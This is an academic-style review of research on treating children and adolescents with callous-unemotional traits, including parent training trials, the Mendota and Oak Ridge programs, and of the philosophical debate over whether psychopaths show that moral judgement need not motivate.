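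Facci, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Parenting and Children's Conduct Problems*, surveyed 136 Italian mothers of children aged three to five. Mothers of more callous children praised them less and felt less warmth towards them, even after the researchers controlled for conduct problems. Harsh punishment was linked to conduct problems, but not to CU traits once conduct problems were controlled for. Frick and his colleagues found the same division among arrested adolescents. Facci and her colleagues also expected the link between parenting and conduct problems to depend on how callous the child was, but they found no significant evidence that it did. Their test was weak, because few ordinary preschoolers are both very callous and badly behaved. Even so, the result leaves less support for the claim that callous children respond differently to parenting than for the simpler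 claim that their parents are less warm.

### How parent training works

Treatment trials are better evidence than surveys because researchers change what parents do and then see whether the child changes. The usual treatment for young children with conduct problems is parent management training, in which a therapist teaches the parents to treat the child. *Time-Out with Young Children* traces it to the work of Constance Hanf and Gerald Patterson in the 1960s. Parents first play with the child and follow the child's lead, to improve the relationship. They then learn to give clear instructions and to respond calmly and predictably to bad behavior, often with time-out, a few minutes without toys or attention.

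Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen (2021), in *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits*, explain Patterson's theory of why such training is needed. Suppose a boy screams when his mother tells him to turn off the television, and she gives in. He learns that screaming gets him what he wants, and because he then stops, she learns that giving in ends the screaming. Both are likely to do the same the next day. Parent training tries to break this pattern by making screaming useless and cooperation worthwhile.

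*The Efficacy of Parent Management Training With or Without Involving the Child*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies of 2,023 children aged 2 to 13, found that the training reduced disruptive behavior more than a waiting list did. But Patterson's pattern seems to matter less for callous children, according to Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen, so the training may address only part of their problem.

### Time-out and reward

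In 2005 Dadds and his colleague David Hawes reported how young boys with conduct problems responded to each part of parent training. The callous boys improved as much as the others when parents learned to encourage good behavior, but those whose CU traits remained high improved far less than the others when parents learned to use mild penalties such as time-out.

This fits the idea that callous children respond normally to rewards but weakly to punishment. However, parents usually learn to reward good behavior before they learn to use time-out. By then, the easier problems may already have improved, leaving mostly the worst behavior, which callous boys tend to show more of. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to teach some parents time-out first.

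In *Affective and Behavioral Responses to Time-Out in Preschool Children With Conduct Problems*, Kimonis, Cooper and colleagues (2025) watched 87 young children whose parents were learning to use time-out. When a parent first put them in time-out, the more callous children were calmer than the others, but they didn't behave any worse or stay there any longer. After at least three weeks of this discipline, most of the children in the study obeyed their parents well enough to get through a treatment session without a time-out for disobedience.

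A child can therefore be fairly calm about a punishment and still respond to it. Time-out removes attention and play, so a child who enjoys those has a reason to avoid it even if she feels neither fear nor shame. The children's calmness supports Lykken's view that punishment upsets some children less than others, but their obedience is evidence against the stronger claim that discipline has no effect on them. However, a child may become more obedient without caring more about other people.

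### Improving and still ending worse

Many clinicians have believed that callous children respond poorly to treatment. Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen report that in 18 of the 20 studies in an earlier review, people with high CU traits had worse outcomes than people with conduct problems alone. Many of these studies took place in custody or residential care, and some didn't clearly describe the treatment.

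A child who starts treatment with more severe problems can improve as much as other children and still finish worse off than they do. Suppose two boys begin treatment with conduct scores of 70 and 85, on a scale where anything above 60 is a serious problem. Both scores fall by 20 points, which leaves the first boy at 50, below the threshold, and the second at 65, still above it. Someone comparing only the final scores could conclude that treatment had failed the second boy, though it helped him just as much.

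A 2023 meta-analysis by Perlstein, Waller and colleagues found that conduct problems fell by about one standard deviation with treatment, both in children with high CU traits and in those without them. The children with high CU traits started with worse problems, however, and often still had worse problems when treatment ended. *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits* also reports this difference at the end of treatment. Treatment can therefore help these children, but they may need it to be longer or more intensive.

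However, treatment may not have caused all of the similar improvement. Perlstein and her co-authors included studies without a control group, and parents tend to seek help when a child is at his worst, so some of the children would have improved anyway. Such improvement is likely to be greater among callous children, because children with very high scores on one occasion tend to score closer to average on the next. If so, treatment helped the callous children somewhat less than the figures suggest.

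The meta-analysis found no overall effect of treatment on CU traits themselves, as Waaler, Bergseth and colleagues (2024) note in *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*. The traits did fall when treatment included parent training, even after Perlstein's team adjusted for the children's ages, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A typical child whose behavior had clearly improved was therefore about as callous as before.

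Some children may change more than the average suggests. Hawes and Dadds, in *Stability and malleability of callous-unemotional traits during treatment for childhood conduct problems*, expected the traits to be highly stable in young boys whose parents received training, but some boys' scores fell. Different variables predicted later CU traits and later conduct problems, which suggests that the lower CU scores were not just another sign of better conduct. They could still partly reflect how parents see their children. A mother who no longer fights with her son every evening may rate his concern for other people's feelings more generously on a questionnaire.

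### A treatment designed for callous children

If callous children respond well to rewards and warmth but poorly to punishment, a treatment designed around this should work better. Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022), in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*, tested one with 43 families in Sydney. The children were aged 3 to 7 and had serious conduct problems and high CU traits. The researchers randomly assigned 21 families to standard parent–child interaction therapy, in which a therapist watches through a one-way mirror and coaches the parent through a headset. The other 22 received an adapted version.

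In the adapted version, therapists coached parents to be warm and affectionate during play, as well as to praise the child and follow the child's lead. Parents still used time-out, but the child could also earn tokens for obeying and being kind. After the usual 14 weekly sessions, the adapted group had seven more, which taught children to recognize when other people were upset and respond helpfully. Parents demonstrated these skills, practiced them with the child in role play and rewarded the child for using them. Families in the standard group instead received seven weekly telephone calls, averaging about 14 minutes each.

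This table shows the percentage of children who completed treatment and whose scores improved by more than measurement error would easily explain.

| What parents rated | Standard, after treatment | Standard, three months later | Adapted, after treatment | Adapted, three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the child misbehaved | 87% | 71% | 88% | 88% |
| How many behaviors were a problem for the parent | 73% | 53% | 88% | 88% |
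| CU traits | 27% | 27% | 40% | 29% |
| Affective empathy | 13% | 19% | 6% | 7% |

During treatment, conduct improved by similar amounts in the two groups. Over the next three months, the standard group lost some of its gains and the adapted group kept them. The difference was statistically significant only for the number of behaviors that parents considered a problem (0.73 standard deviations). Fleming and colleagues point out that this scale reflects how much misbehavior parents will tolerate, so the adapted version may have changed the parents' attitudes more than the children's behavior. The adapted version also gave families more time with a therapist, which could have made the improvement last longer. About two thirds of the children in the follow-up interviews no longer had a diagnosis of conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, and the adapted version had no advantage here.

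Average CU scores fell significantly in both groups, but most children's scores didn't change much. Given the questionnaire's reliability, a child's score had to fall by roughly 8 to 11 points out of 72 to count as a real improvement, and fewer than a third of the children were still that far below their starting scores at follow-up.

The results for empathy are especially disappointing because the extra sessions were meant to increase it. Only one child in the adapted group had clearly improved by the follow-up, compared with three in the standard group. The standard group began with much lower empathy and so had more room to improve, but this can't explain why so few children improved in the adapted group. *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits* wrongly cites this randomized trial as evidence that coaching parents in warmth makes callous children more empathic. An earlier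 study of 23 families did report greater empathy after the adapted treatment, but it had no comparison group.

The adapted treatment mainly targets the problems of the primary variant, such as weak reactions to punishment. An anxious child with the secondary variant might need help with fear more than token rewards. Fleming and her co-authors didn't report separate results for the two variants, so their averages could hide a treatment that works well for one and poorly for the other.

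### Whether values changed

Tokens can change what a child does without changing how she feels about other people. In the earlier example, the girl with the weak reaction is 0.3 better off if she grabs the toy, even allowing for the boy's crying. If her parents give her a token worth +0.4 whenever she leaves the toy alone, she will leave it alone. But, like a scolding, the token doesn't make his crying bother her more, so she will start grabbing again if the tokens stop.

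If the treatment had mainly changed the incentives, we would expect conduct to worsen after it ended, as it did in Fleming's standard group. But conduct that stays good doesn't prove that the children have acquired new values. The parents in the adapted group may have kept giving tokens, or the children may have formed a habit of behaving well. A child who has stopped hitting may also be getting on better with other children, and their company could reward her as effectively as tokens did.

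None of the trial's measures could settle this. The children's parents, who knew about the treatment, provided every rating, and Fleming and colleagues didn't report how the children behaved towards other people when their parents were absent. A better test would resemble Kochanska's staged accidents. An unfamiliar adult would pretend to hurt her hand while the child was playing, with no parent in the room and no reward for helping. Observers who didn't know which treatment the child had received would record whether the child stopped playing or tried to help, and sensors would measure whether the child's body reacted. The researchers would run this test before treatment and again a year after the last token.

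Practice could explain an increase in helping alone. An increase in both helping and the bodily reaction to other people's pain would be harder to explain unless that pain had come to bother the child more. The fit view predicts that the right treatment could produce both increases, while the missing-response view predicts that the bodily reaction would stay weak.

Two trials by Dadds and his colleagues, which Fleming and her co-authors describe, came closer to testing whether emotional training makes callous children care. In 2012 they added lessons in recognizing emotions to parent training for 195 children aged 6 to 16. Among those with high CU traits, the lessons improved empathy and reduced conduct problems more than parent training alone did. But becoming better at recognizing emotions, or more affected by them, didn't explain the improvement in the children's conduct, so the lessons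 must have worked in some other way, perhaps by getting parents and children to talk to each other more.

The 2019 trial followed from Dadds's idea that callous children miss other people's feelings because they seldom look at their eyes. It included 40 children aged 3 to 8 with conduct disorders and high CU traits. Some parents learned to encourage eye contact and emotional closeness, while others learned to follow the child's lead in play. Parents trained to encourage eye contact became warmer, but their children's conduct and CU traits improved no more than those of the other children. On average, CU traits remained at a clinical level. This is evidence against the idea that more eye contact is enough, though a few weeks of training may be too little to make up for years without much eye contact.

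### Newer programs

The Summer Treatment Program is an intensive behavior therapy run like a day camp, in which staff reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior all day. Staff also record what each child does, so researchers don't have to rely only on parents' impressions. *A Review of the Summer Treatment Program (STP) for Youth* (2025) concludes that the program is promising for children with conduct problems and CU traits, but that the studies have been small and lacked long follow-up. It also acknowledges that the program might make some children worse. One possible reason is that badly behaved children in a group can learn bad behavior from each other.

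The camp also illustrates why behavior during treatment is a poor guide to values. A boy who shares a ball to earn points shows that he understands the rules and likes the prizes. The staff would learn more by seeing whether he shares with a younger child at home after the camp ends, when he earns no points for it.

*Integrating parent management training and emotion coaching for young children* (Katz, Kerns and colleagues, 2025) describes another program, for callous children aged three to seven. The program combines parent training with coaching parents in how to respond to a child's emotions. The article reports no results. In Facci's Italian survey, how mothers responded to their children's emotions was unrelated to CU traits or conduct problems, so there is little reason yet to expect this coaching to work better than warmth and praise.

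### Violent adolescents

Parents have less control over a 16-year-old than over a 4-year-old, and an adolescent may have practiced violence for years. There is also much less research on treating adolescents than on treating young children. Waaler and her co-authors looked for controlled studies of psychological treatment for callous adolescents that measured both CU traits and antisocial behavior. They screened about 18,000 abstracts and found eight studies, with 1,290 participants in total. Only three of the eight followed the adolescents after treatment ended, and half of the eight had a high risk of bias because of missing data.

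One of the most encouraging results comes from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center, which opened in Wisconsin in 1995. It takes boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons have failed to control. Its founders thought that punishment by guards often made such a boy more defiant, and his defiance brought harsher punishment, until he had nothing left to lose. Patterson saw a similar cycle in families, with much lower stakes.

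Staff at Mendota try to reverse the cycle. They rate each boy's behavior throughout the day, and his ratings determine his privileges the next day. Good behavior is therefore rewarded quickly, and a boy who behaves terribly on Monday can start earning privileges back on Tuesday. Therapists keep working with a boy even after he has attacked someone.

In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared 56 boys treated at Mendota with 85 who had received the usual treatment in juvenile prisons. All had marked psychopathic features on the youth version of Hare's checklist. During the next two years, the boys who had received the usual treatment were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence in the community. This held after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. But officials had decided where each boy went, rather than assigning the boys at random, and the researchers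 could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded. For example, the boys who stayed at Mendota may have been more willing to change.

The boys' improvement lasted after they left the center and its daily ratings, so it is more impressive than good behavior during treatment. It still doesn't show that they had come to care about the people they might have hurt. A boy could commit fewer assaults because he had learned to walk away from quarrels or had found that cooperation gets him more of what he wants. The study also can't show how well the treatment works for callous boys from ordinary homes. Many violent young offenders have been abused, and for them several months with patient adults might restore reactions they once had.

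The boys' motives matter much less to the people they would otherwise have attacked. If Mendota caused the difference, it prevented a great deal of harm, even if it gave no one a conscience. Much of the pessimism about treating psychopathy comes from expecting treatment to instil a conscience as well as prevent harm.

### The Oak Ridge program

Much of that pessimism comes from a program for adult offenders at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric institution in Penetanguishene, Ontario. From the late 1960s, its doctors ran a "therapeutic community" in which patients were supposed to develop concern for others by living closely together and treating one another. In 1992 Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier compared men who had spent at least two years in the program with similar offenders who had not, most of whom had gone to prison. They used old files to score the men on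 Hare's checklist and followed their records for about ten years on average.

| Group | Treated men who were violent again | Untreated men who were violent again |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men | 77% | 55% |
| Other men | 22% | 39% |

Treatment was associated with less violence in the other men and more in the psychopathic men. Rice and her colleagues suggested that both groups had learned to understand feelings, talk about them and get on with people. They thought the other men used these skills to live more peacefully, while the psychopathic men used them to manipulate and exploit people. If this is right, the program improved the psychopathic men's cognitive empathy without making them care about anyone. But the researchers worked from old records, so they couldn't test what the men had learned or how they had used it.

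The program was very different from modern treatment. Patients had to take part. They spent up to 80 hours a week in groups they mostly ran themselves, and had little contact with professional staff. Those who resisted could end up in a disciplinary unit. Doctors gave some patients LSD and other drugs to break down their defenses. In the "Total Encounter Capsule", groups of naked men spent days together in a small windowless room and drank liquid food through tubes in the wall. In 2020 an Ontario judge found the province and two of the doctors liable for harm to former patients.

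Two years of abuse might have made a man more violent, whatever he had learned about feelings. Abuse alone doesn't easily explain why the treated nonpsychopathic men did better than their untreated counterparts, but it may have affected the two groups differently. A community run by patients would also have given a manipulative man plenty of practice at controlling people. Rice and her colleagues matched the men from their files instead of assigning them at random, so the treated psychopathic men could have been more dangerous from the start in ways the files didn't record.

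The study is therefore good evidence against running a program like Oak Ridge, but weak evidence that psychopathic adults are untreatable. It provides even less evidence about children. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* said in 2017 that no psychological treatment was yet proven for children with both conduct problems and CU traits, but it also rejected the idea that such children are untreatable. The later trials support the view that they can be treated, at least for their conduct.

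Rice's explanation raises a concern about teaching callous children to recognize distress, because a child who reads other people better but cares no more about them might become better at exploiting them. In Dadds's 2012 trial, callous children behaved better after such lessons, which is somewhat reassuring. But their parents were also rewarding good behavior at home, and a young child has few chances to profit from manipulating people. Researchers would have to follow these children into adulthood to learn how they used the skill once nobody was rewarding them for using it kindly.

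## Whether psychopaths show that moral judgement need not motivate

Cleckley's young patient usually agreed that she had done wrong when her parents caught her in a lie, but she soon lied again. If she meant what she said, she could believe that lying was wrong without being at all reluctant to lie. Some philosophers think this is impossible. On their view, she can't really have believed that lying was wrong. Others think it is possible and cite people like her as evidence.

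### The argument from psychopathy

Motivational internalism is the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is necessarily motivated to some degree not to do it, although greed or anger can outweigh that motive. Externalists deny that the link is necessary. They think most people who believe stealing is wrong are reluctant to steal because they also care about morality, or about the people they would be stealing from. Someone without that concern could hold the same belief and feel no reluctance.

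The argument against internalism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is motivated to some degree not to do it.
2. Some psychopathic people sincerely judge that certain acts are wrong.
3. At least some of these people are not motivated at all to avoid those acts.
4. Internalism is therefore false.

Internalists say that moral judgement necessarily motivates, so a single person who judged an act wrong without being moved at all would refute them. That person would only have to be possible. In the 1980s the American philosopher David Brink argued from an imaginary "amoralist", who accepts that some acts are wrong and doesn't care. Brink pointed out that people have long taken the question "Why should I be moral?" seriously. If nobody could recognize a moral requirement without being moved by it, it would be hard to see what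 someone who asked that question wanted.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gave a fuller example in 1999. A man called Patrick agrees that it would be right to help a stranger who faces political persecution, but says he has no interest in doing so. He might be lying or depressed, or he might not care about doing what is right. Svavarsdóttir thinks that internalists, who rule out the last explanation before looking at any evidence, should justify doing so.

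Internalists can reply that people sometimes seem to imagine things that make no sense, such as a largest prime number. A real amoralist would be much harder to dismiss, so externalists became interested in psychopathy.

Internalists also have a positive argument. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith observed that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motives usually change too. If a friend convinces her that she has been supporting the wrong political party, she starts wanting to vote for the other one. To explain this, externalists have to say that she wanted all along to do whatever was right. Smith objects that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, not only about doing what is right. But a person can care about both. The example also concerns a good person, so it can't show that a bad person's motives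 would change in the same way.

In 2002, Shaun Nichols used psychopathy to argue against a related view, moral rationalism, which holds that moral requirements are requirements of reason. He argued that psychopathic people reason about as well as anyone and lack only certain emotional responses. If so, their amorality isn't a failure of reason. Chris Zarpentine makes a similar argument against Smith, who is a rationalist as well as an internalist.

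### Saying "wrong" in inverted commas

The best-known internalist reply comes from the English philosopher R. M. Hare (no relation to Robert Hare of the checklist), who pointed out in 1952 that people can use moral words to report other people's standards. An atheist might say that working on the Sabbath is a "sin" and mean only that believers count it as one. On this view, a psychopathic man who says that stealing is wrong is using "wrong" in the same inverted-commas sense. He hasn't made the kind of judgement internalists are talking about, so premise 2 is false.

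Smith also compares moral words to color words. A woman blind from birth might learn to apply color words correctly with the help of an instrument, but it would still be debatable whether she fully understood them. Likewise, using moral words correctly may not show that someone fully understands them.

This reply saves internalism only if something other than the missing motivation shows that a person doesn't mean what he says. Otherwise nobody could ever count as a counterexample, and internalists would only be explaining how they use the word "judge", not making a claim about people.

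Nichols told students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and asked them whether this man really understood that it was wrong. Most said he did. This is some evidence that people ordinarily think someone can understand that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, though the students may have meant only that he knew the rule.

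A more direct test of the reply is to compare what people find acceptable with what they think society finds acceptable. Someone who only reports society's standards should give the same answers to both questions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked American online workers one question or the other. Those with more psychopathic traits differed from the rest partly in what they thought society accepted and partly in what they accepted themselves, so they seem to have standards of their own. But few of these workers can have been anything like Cleckley's patients.

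The best evidence for the inverted-commas reply comes from prisoners. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes a test in which a word such as "murder" appears just before the prisoner responds to something else. In most people, the word triggers a negative reaction in under a second, which biases the response before they can control it. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed this bias. In those high in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs had much less effect or none, although other unpleasant material affected them normally. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopathic people can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that their moral talk is in inverted commas.

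This is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on how the prisoners behave. But the test measures a quick reaction, and people can sincerely believe things that don't match their quick reactions. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the test with research on implicit bias, in which people who endorse racial equality still react more negatively to some races than to others. Few would deny that these people believe in equality. Similarly, someone persuaded by an argument that eating meat is wrong may have no negative reaction to the word "steak". If people can hold a moral belief without the matching reaction, the lack of that reaction in psychopathic prisoners doesn't show that they lack the belief.

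The dispute has legal consequences. In many places, a defendant is not criminally responsible if a mental disorder left him unable to appreciate that his act was wrong, and in law, appreciating this takes more than knowing it. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks courts should find psychopathic offenders not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure institutions for treatment.

### Telling moral rules from conventions

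Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued in 2008 that psychopathic people lack the concepts they would need to make moral judgements. A small child who thinks "wrong" means "against the rules" hasn't yet grasped what adults mean by "morally wrong". If psychopathic adults are like this child, they are not counterexamples to internalism. Researchers can test whether someone has a concept without looking at what motivates him, so this reply doesn't make internalism trivially true.

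The usual test, which Blair used, is whether a person distinguishes moral rules from conventions such as not talking in class. Neil Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three reliably make this distinction.

In 1995 Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic men and ten other men in British high-security hospitals. The psychopathic men did not make the distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong. Many philosophers have relied on this small study.

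Some philosophers have misunderstood Blair's findings about psychopaths. Philippa Foot asked why an amoral man couldn't treat the moral "should" as most people treat the "should" of etiquette, as giving him no reason to act. Zarpentine says that this seems to be precisely how psychopathic people think. But the psychopathic men Blair studied treated etiquette like morality. They tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it.

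Blair suspected that these men, who hoped to be released, wanted to show that they had learned society's rules, and that they condemned everything on the list because they couldn't tell which rules were special. But a man who could tell might have given the same answers out of caution. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), add that the scenarios were written for children, and that psychopathic adolescents made the opposite error, treating most acts as permissible. It is unclear why one emotional deficit should have opposite effects at different ages.

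In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told 109 prisoners that only half of the acts on a list were morally wrong and asked them to pick out which, so the prisoners had no incentive to condemn everything. IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits predicted how well a prisoner did, but total psychopathy scores did not. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

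This result undermines the main evidence for Kennett and Fine's reply, but it doesn't help much against Hare's. The new format stops prisoners from exaggerating, but it also gives them a right answer to look for. They can get full marks by picking the acts that other people consider morally wrong, even if they have no moral views of their own.

The moral/conventional findings also create a difficulty for Nichols. He argues that psychopathic people make genuine moral judgements, and that this refutes Smith's claims about the meaning of moral words. He also argues that their moral judgement is defective because their emotions are, and that this refutes the idea that moral judgement comes from reason. Both could be true if the defect is small. But the worse psychopathic people did on Blair's test, the more easily an internalist could say that they weren't making moral judgements at all.

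### Dilemmas and moral reasoning

Cima and colleagues tested 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. The men read 21 dilemmas about harming one person for some benefit, usually to save several others. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were more willing to cause impersonal harm than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly.

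The title of the study claims much more than these results show. With groups of this size, the study had about a two in three chance of missing a real difference of half a standard deviation between the psychopathic men and the men with no record. The psychopathic men were more willing than both other groups to cause harm in most of the personal dilemmas that involved saving others, in four of them by 20 to 40 percentage points. The question used, "Would you do it?", also measures what a man would choose, not whether he thinks it would be right. The three groups did score about the same on a separate questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal.

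Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 students ten dilemmas and asked whether they would harm one person to save others and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. Externalists would expect this pattern in people who care less about morality. But the students weren't psychopaths, and they faced no consequences for saying what they would do in an imaginary dilemma.

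*Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* measured judgements of wrongness more directly. Female prisoners rated how serious a transgression each picture in a series showed, and their ratings were essentially unrelated to their scores on Hare's checklist (all correlations below 0.09).

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Some studies used dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Others used tests of moral reasoning, which ask people what matters most in a decision such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. A positive correlation in this table means that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm the one person, or gave less advanced reasons.

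| Results combined | Samples | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2 percent of the differences between people, and even that may be too high, given the gap between published and unpublished studies. Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people don't have a pronounced, general deficit in moral judgement.

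The conclusion is reasonable for people with psychopathic traits in general, but there is little evidence about psychopaths. Only 344 of the 4,376 participants, in eight of the samples, had a score on a version of Hare's checklist. Most of the others were students or members of the public who filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The dilemmas are also a poor test of premise 2. Philosophers disagree about whether to push the man off the bridge, so someone who would push him hasn't made an obvious moral mistake. Premise 2 requires only that psychopathic people sincerely judge some acts to be wrong, and few of these studies asked about a clear case such as robbing a stranger.

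In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits considered harm (correlation −0.26) and fairness (−0.17) less relevant when deciding whether something is wrong, but did not give significantly less weight to loyalty. Such people may therefore judge some harmful acts less severely, as well as being less moved by the judgement. Internalists would expect this, because if a moral judgement always motivates, someone who is moved very little by suffering should also be slower to conclude that causing it is wrong.

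### How philosophers have used the data

Many philosophers have argued that psychopathic people aren't morally responsible because the abilities they need for moral reasoning are too impaired. In *Philosophers On Psychopaths*, Jalava and Griffiths (2017) examined the research behind this argument and concluded that the research doesn't support it. Philosophers who hold the opposite view can be just as careless. "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care" is a memorable summary of externalism, but Cima and colleagues didn't measure whether the 14 men cared about right and wrong. They measured stress hormones while the men themselves went through an unpleasant test, and found no significant rise in the psychopathic men.

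Larsen says in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* that researchers are increasingly abandoning the idea that an emotional disorder impairs psychopathic people's moral judgement, because that judgement seems sound. Psychopathic people may judge soundly either because moral judgement does not depend on emotion or because they have more ordinary emotion than their reputation suggests. In a 2025 book, Larsen found no good evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy, which favors the second explanation.

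This is awkward for the argument against internalism, which depends on there being people who make normal moral judgements but are entirely unmoved by them. Much of the evidence that psychopathic people judge normally comes from studies in which checklist totals were unrelated to moral judgement. But checklist totals are often unrelated to the results in studies of emotion too. Someone who takes the null results at face value in both fields will accept premise 2 but doubt premise 3, while someone who distrusts them because the checklist mixes different kinds of people will doubt that they establish premise 2.

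### Adults with prefrontal damage

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies proposed a different counterexample, which avoids some of these problems. She pointed to adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower central part of the front of the brain. Most had lived ordinary lives before the damage. Such people often behave irresponsibly but can still say what someone ought to do, and one well-studied patient did well on a test of moral reasoning. They don't sweat at pictures that upset other people, which Roskies took as a sign that their moral judgements no longer motivate them.

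Patients whose brains were injured in adulthood had learned what "wrong" means in the usual way and applied it for decades, unlike the two patients whose damage dated from infancy. An internalist therefore can't reply that they never acquired moral concepts, as one might about psychopathic people. The internalist would have to say that the injury destroyed their grasp of the word but left them able to use it correctly.

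The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Moral judgment and motivation* presents Roskies's argument as a challenge to the strongest form of internalism, but the argument isn't conclusive. Michael Cholbi replied in 2006 that what the patients say doesn't establish what they believe, because people also show their beliefs in what they do. The patients' moral judgement isn't entirely normal either. Cima and colleagues report that such patients are unusually willing to endorse personal harms that save others. The evidence about motivation is also indirect, since a patient could fail to sweat at a picture of an injury and still be slightly reluctant to injure someone.

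Severe depression may be a better counterexample than brain damage or psychopathy. Zarpentine quotes Michael Stocker, who pointed out in 1979 that despair, exhaustion or apathy can cut people off from what they value. Suppose a woman has worked for years for a famine charity and then becomes so depressed that she can't care whether anyone eats. She still thinks it is wrong to ignore the hungry. It would be strange to say that she had stopped understanding the word "wrong" or had started using it in inverted commas, particularly if her concern returns when she recovers. It remains unclear whether she has no motivation at all or just too little to act on.

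### Weak motivation or none

The same doubt applies to psychopathic people. The boy's crying is enough to stop the girl with the weak reaction from grabbing a toy she hardly wants, though someone watching her might conclude that it means nothing to her. If moral judgements motivated psychopathic people this weakly, a long criminal record would be compatible with internalism, which requires only some motivation. Jones and colleagues found that boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less guilt than other boys, but far from none.

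To find out whether a man has any motivation at all, researchers would have to remove whatever might outweigh it. They could let him choose 20 times in private between two buttons that pay the same, one of which also gives a stranger a mild shock. If he didn't care, he would press each button about half the time, and there would be only about a 2 percent chance that he would avoid the shock 15 or more times. If he avoided it that often, something must be motivating him to avoid it.

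A man who avoids shocking a stranger might do so because he dislikes hearing someone yelp, rather than because he judges it wrong. Researchers could test this by repeating the choices with two strangers, one who has agreed to the shocks for a fair payment and one who hasn't. The pain would be the same, but most people would say that only the second stranger was wronged. A man who agreed, but avoided shocking both equally often, would seem to be responding to their pain and not to the wrongness of causing it. He would be a problem for internalists even though he behaved rather well, because his moral judgement would not seem to be motivating him.

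A psychopathic man may also fail to make the moral judgement when he acts. *The Selves and the Shoemaker* (Finlay, 2011) criticizes the philosopher David Shoemaker's argument that because psychopathic people are emotionally deficient, they are insensitive to moral reasons and therefore not criminally responsible. "Insensitivity" can mean failing to notice a reason or noticing it and not being moved. If Newman is right about attention, a thief intent on a handbag may overlook its owner's distress and not think that stealing is wrong, even if he would sincerely say in an interview that it is. Internalists could then accept that the thief sincerely believes stealing is wrong but deny that he judged the theft wrong when he committed it. Kennett and Fine make a similar point about patients with brain damage, whose answers to researchers don't show what they judge during a real situation.

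### Internalism for rational or normal people

Many internalists accept that a sincere moral judgement can fail to motivate, so they limit their thesis. Eggers, in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, describes the limited version, on which anyone who judges an act wrong and is psychologically normal, practically rational or virtuous is necessarily motivated to some extent not to do it. Depressed and psychopathic people who don't meet the condition are then not counterexamples. Eggers thinks philosophers have been too quick to give up the original thesis.

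Two of the three conditions, "normal" and "virtuous", leave the internalist thesis with little substance. If "normal" means typical, externalists can accept the thesis, because they also think most people care about morality. If "normal" means being moved by moral judgements, the thesis is true by definition. It is also true by definition if the condition is "virtuous", since being moved by moral judgements is part of being virtuous.

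The condition that the person be rational is more substantial. According to Smith, to judge that an act is right is to judge that you would want to do it if you were fully rational. Someone who makes this judgement but doesn't want to do the act is therefore irrational by her own standard, like a woman who thinks she has every reason to see a dentist but can't make herself want to go. This explains why the link between judgement and motivation might be more than a coincidence. But it defends internalism against the example of psychopaths only if amoral people are irrational.

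Zarpentine argues that some psychopaths may not be irrational. For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and reasons correctly, which includes trying to make her desires fit together. A cold person could apparently meet all these conditions. Smith can't also require true beliefs about what is worth wanting, because on his account that depends on what fully rational people want. He hopes that such people would come to want the same things, and says it is intellectually arrogant to reject what nearly everybody else thinks. Zarpentine replies that nobody has shown that rational people would agree. Where people have come to agree, as they have about slavery, it may be because sad stories changed their feelings.

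Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, likewise argues that calling amoral people irrational is either factually false or conceptually confused. The claim is false if "irrational" means bad at getting what one wants and some amoral people are good at it. Stretching the word to cover indifference to morality would only rename that indifference, not explain it.

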